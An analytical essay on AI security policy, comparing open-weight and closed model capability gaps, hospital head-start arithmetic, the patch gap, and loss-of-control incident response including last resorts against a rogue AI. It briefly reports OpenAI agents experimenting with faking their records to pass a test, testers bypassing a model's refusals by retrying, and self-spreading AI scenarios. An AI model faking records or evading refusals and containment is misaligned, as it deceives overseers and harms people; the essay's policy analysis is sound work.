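Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have required treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and other countries can match the best models within months. A government that wanted its restrictions to last would have to keep adding to them. It might start by licensing the leading companies, then ban open-weight models,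 and eventually control which research people could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan want anyone who proposes such controls to explain where the restrictions would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" if it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies instead of attackers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The export order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 arguably had all three. Officials acted on a reported way around the models' safeguards rather than on an attack, the burden fell on Anthropic, and no other agency reviewed the decision. Kapoor and Narayanan object much less to government tests before release, which could give defenders more time.

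They also cite earlier restrictions that governments abandoned. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas an AI model can find a security flaw for an attacker as easily as for a defender.

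Restricting models can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack with an open-weight model because the leading American ones refused to help. That model's developer, Z.ai, has since offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also acknowledged that it can't control what people do with its newer model, GLM-5.3, once they have the weights.

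### The case for restriction

Thompson accepts that attack and defence normally reach a new balance after a new technology appears. Self-improving AI worries him because no earlier technology could transform itself. Cars, he writes, didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. If AI transformed itself in a comparable way, defences built for this year's models might be useless against next year's. He thinks this risk could justify stopping companies from selling some products, though Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he is vague about which.

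Keeping some models closed also has more practical benefits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the time before open-weight models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare. A company that keeps its weights private can also watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Few comparable safeguards exist for open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. AISI doesn't call for a ban on open-weight models, and it uses them in its own safety research.

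The argument for restricting models is strongest when the harm can't be undone. A hospital can restore lost files from a backup, but deaths in an engineered pandemic are permanent. People usually improve their defences after something has gone wrong, and a large enough disaster might leave them unable to do so.

### How much time does restriction buy?

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough answer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high as each major open-weight model on an index of overall ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

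Most estimates for hacking are longer. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A later test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has broadly held since then, although both kinds of model have become much better at hacking.

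| Ability | Open-weight models compared | How far behind | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best available on 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one on 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |
| Overall | The best available from January to May 2026, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
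| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three simulated networks | About 5 months | AISI |

The choice of test affects these numbers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking, the reverse of the usual pattern. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means little, but all the estimates support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the gap is months rather than years.

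None of these estimates measures the effect of a law. The gap exists because the leading companies keep their weights private and their competitors need time to catch up. A ban on American open-weight models would barely slow attackers, who could download better Chinese ones. To lengthen the gap, the United States would have to slow Chinese developers or persuade China to restrict releases too. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have given up on keeping these abilities from attackers. In June, the agencies urged organisations to prepare.

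Defenders can get a head start longer than the gap if companies let them use a new model before its public release. However, the estimates cover only overall ability and hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. It is largely unknown how much time restricting models gives defenders against biological weapons.

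### What are a few months worth?

Suppose 1,000 hospitals share a weakness that a new model can exploit. Defenders get the model first, and each month a fixed share of the remaining exposed hospitals fix the weakness. The table shows how many are still exposed when attackers get an equally capable model.

| Exposed hospitals that fix the weakness each month | No head start | 3-month head start | 6-month head start |
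| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 729 | 531 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 343 | 118 |

Suppose restricting a model gives 1,000 hospitals a head start to fix a weakness before attackers can exploit it. If no hospital acts, the head start protects none of them. If 10% of the hospitals still vulnerable fix the weakness each month, extending the head start from three months to six protects another 198. Keeping it at three months but raising the monthly share to 30% protects another 386. Restriction and resilience work better together, because the same three-month extension protects 225 more hospitals at the 30% rate. Even then, an attacker who needs only one victim could still target the 118 hospitals that haven't fixed the weakness.

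Delay helps less against a catastrophe that could happen in any year. Suppose that once attackers have a certain ability, each year carries a 2% chance of a disaster nobody can recover from. The chance of disaster over ten years is then about 18%. If attackers get the ability six months later and nobody uses the extra time, that chance falls by less than one percentage point. Defences that halved the yearly risk would reduce the ten-year chance to just under 10%.

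Supporters of restriction could reply that perhaps nobody knows how to halve the risk, and that a restriction lasting the whole ten years would be better than either. That is a good argument if such a restriction is possible, but the evidence suggests that it isn't possible for hacking.

### Lessons from worms and bug-finding tools

In Kapoor and Narayanan's account of early worms, defences caught up without restrictions on access to computers. Software companies made browsers and operating systems safer, tested their code automatically, got better at distributing fixes and paid outsiders to report flaws. These improvements helped regardless of who was attacking.

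Automated bug-finding tools are a closer precedent for AI. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. A *symbolic execution engine* works out which inputs would lead the program into each part of its code. Kapoor and Narayanan say these tools helped defenders more than attackers and did not need extraordinary controls. They ask why language models, which build on these tools, should need such controls.

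Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition to these defences was painful, and they think government help with cybersecurity might have reduced the harm from early worms. Worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya still did great damage in 2017.

AI can also turn flaws into working attacks. A fuzzer can find a flaw, but an expert usually has to build the attack. Anthropic found in June 2026 that the need for this expertise was no longer much of an obstacle. Its Mythos Preview model used 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser to produce exploits for eight of the repaired flaws. From 21 fixes for Windows, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

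A security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. According to SecurityWeek, Mythos Preview finished all eight Windows attacks within 18 hours, while a Windows fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices. Staff need time to test fixes, and many fixes require downtime (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). Most cyberattacks already exploit known flaws that organisations haven't fixed.

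Attackers don't need a closed model to exploit software flaws. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Users can't protect themselves by updating during this period because they have nothing to install yet. Developers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

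The lessons from computer security also don't transfer well to biology. A company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and distribute.

### What happened after GLM-5.3 came out

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw little public evidence of harm more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, though he thinks the model is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. He argues that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open from the start. Some people had expected much worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom Lambert quotes as saying in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of a model that good at hacking.

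Then people reported a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some called "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

These events are weak evidence for either side. Defenders report flaws to get them fixed, so a wave of reports may partly be a sign that they are using AI well. Lambert also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible, since people could have found the flaws with closed models. The outcome by the end of October looks more like the rough transition Kapoor and Narayanan expected than the disaster Wiblin feared. But defenders had several months to prepare after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If its weights had been public in April, defenders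 might have had less time to fix the same flaws.

### What can people do after a system has spread?

If restricting models and hardening their targets both fail, responders may have to deal with a program already running on other people's machines. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and developers were poorly prepared for this. They had not agreed on warning signs or on what should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers, with few outside checks, and was especially difficult for open-weight models, which people can modify and run unobserved. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises and suggest that governments consider making developers report incidents.

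RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Identifying the attacker would probably be hard in a real emergency too, as it was for Hugging Face in July.

Delay makes copies of an AI harder to remove. If their number doubled every three days, each ten-day delay would leave defenders with about ten times as many to find.

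In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the response into two steps. People first contain the system by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on, and then remove it. They have to finish removing it before reconnecting everything, or it could start spreading again.

Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents, such as a crash set off by trading programs, with automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. People can set these up in advance and reset them quickly. If an AI system deliberately resisted control, officials would instead take increasingly drastic steps and keep them in place until they had confirmed the danger was over. They might start by isolating a few machines and eventually shut down the power supply, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment.

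People may not know at first which kind of incident is happening. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control, but some of them also experimented with faking their records. An automatic cut-off is useful in such cases because it can work before anyone understands the agents' motives.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity.

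| Last resort | What it might achieve | Main problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from spreading or coordinating | There is no single off switch, and a shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control and public safety without removing any copies |
| Setting off nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses | Damage the computers and power supplies the system uses | Many computers might survive, people would lose the power they need to respond, and other countries could mistake it for a nuclear attack |
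| Releasing specialised AI programs | Remove copies or use up the computing power they need | Nobody knows whether this would work, and the new programs could get out of control too |

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a situation therefore matters most. He left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres, which would probably be better if people knew where the system was running. Finding copies early could therefore save a country from having to consider the options in the table.

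Gruetzemacher thinks governments can also make drastic measures less harmful by preparing for them, for example with backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine. Officials would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one. These preparations would help in an ordinary blackout too, so they are useful even if no AI system ever escapes. Gruetzemacher suggests they might also deter a hostile AI system, but this is more speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances and hold back.

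The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a more ambitious case for hardened targets. Defences that could stop a superintelligence would also stop a criminal or hostile state using one, so even open-weight models would no longer threaten humanity's survival. This would be a major advantage over methods that only make one company's model safe. But nobody can test such defences against a superintelligence until one exists.

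### Which safeguards suit which pathway?

In their November 2026 position statement, Kapoor and colleagues call for a broad range of defences and describe resilience as the most neglected of them. The right mix depends on whose decisions could still stop the harm.

| Pathway | Safeguards that fit | A safeguard that would do little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad-adoption | Conditions on use, and income support | Keeping the newest models from the public for six months |
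| Single-actor | Limits on access, and hardened targets | Income support for workers who lose their jobs |
| Developer-only | Containment, and outside audits | A ban on releasing open-weight models |
| Self-spreading | Secure default settings, and incident response | Rules about using AI at work |

Conditions on how AI is used suit harms from broad adoption because the adopters are mostly law-abiding organisations that a regulator can find. If a rule binds every insurer, none of them loses business by keeping a person in charge of difficult claims. Income support helps the clerks who still lose their jobs, though it can't replace the influence they had through their work. Restricting the newest models would do little to prevent these harms, because a model from six months ago may process claims well enough. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but they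 object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Single attackers won't follow conditions on use, so safeguards have to work without their cooperation. Limits on access reduce the number of people who can attack, and hardening targets protects against the rest. Open models are only a short time behind closed ones, which is a reason to put most of the effort against cyberattacks into hardening targets. For biological weapons, access limits deserve more weight, because few people would attempt an attack and the harm could be irreversible. Biological attackers also need dangerous materials or synthetic DNA, which, like enriched uranium, they have to obtain physically.

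Limiting the public's access to a model does not prevent harms from its developer, which already has it. The developer has to contain the model during training and testing, and someone outside the company should check that the containment works. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. Audits should also cover contractors, since one contractor's mistake could affect several companies.

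Most of the protection against a self-spreading system has to be in place before it arrives. Secure default settings and automatic updates reduce the number of machines it can use, and a fast response gives each copy less time to find new machines. Limits on model access might prevent someone from starting such a system, but they can't stop one that is already running.

A safeguard in the wrong place can fail even if everyone obeys it. Suppose a government worried about self-copying programs requires employers to approve AI tools, train staff to use them and appoint someone to oversee them. An animation studio that uses no AI complies without doing anything. But it owns powerful graphics processors for rendering films, and its server has an old security flaw. A program breaks in, copies itself onto the server and starts searching for its next target.

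Nobody at the studio broke the rule, but it didn't affect how many machines each copy tried, how many of them were suitable or how often a break-in succeeded. The rule might even have helped the program if another company was still waiting for approval to use an AI tool that finds security flaws. It could still be useful at an insurance company, where people decide how to use AI every day. The studio needed a server that installed security updates automatically and someone to disconnect it when it began sending huge files to unknown recipients at night.
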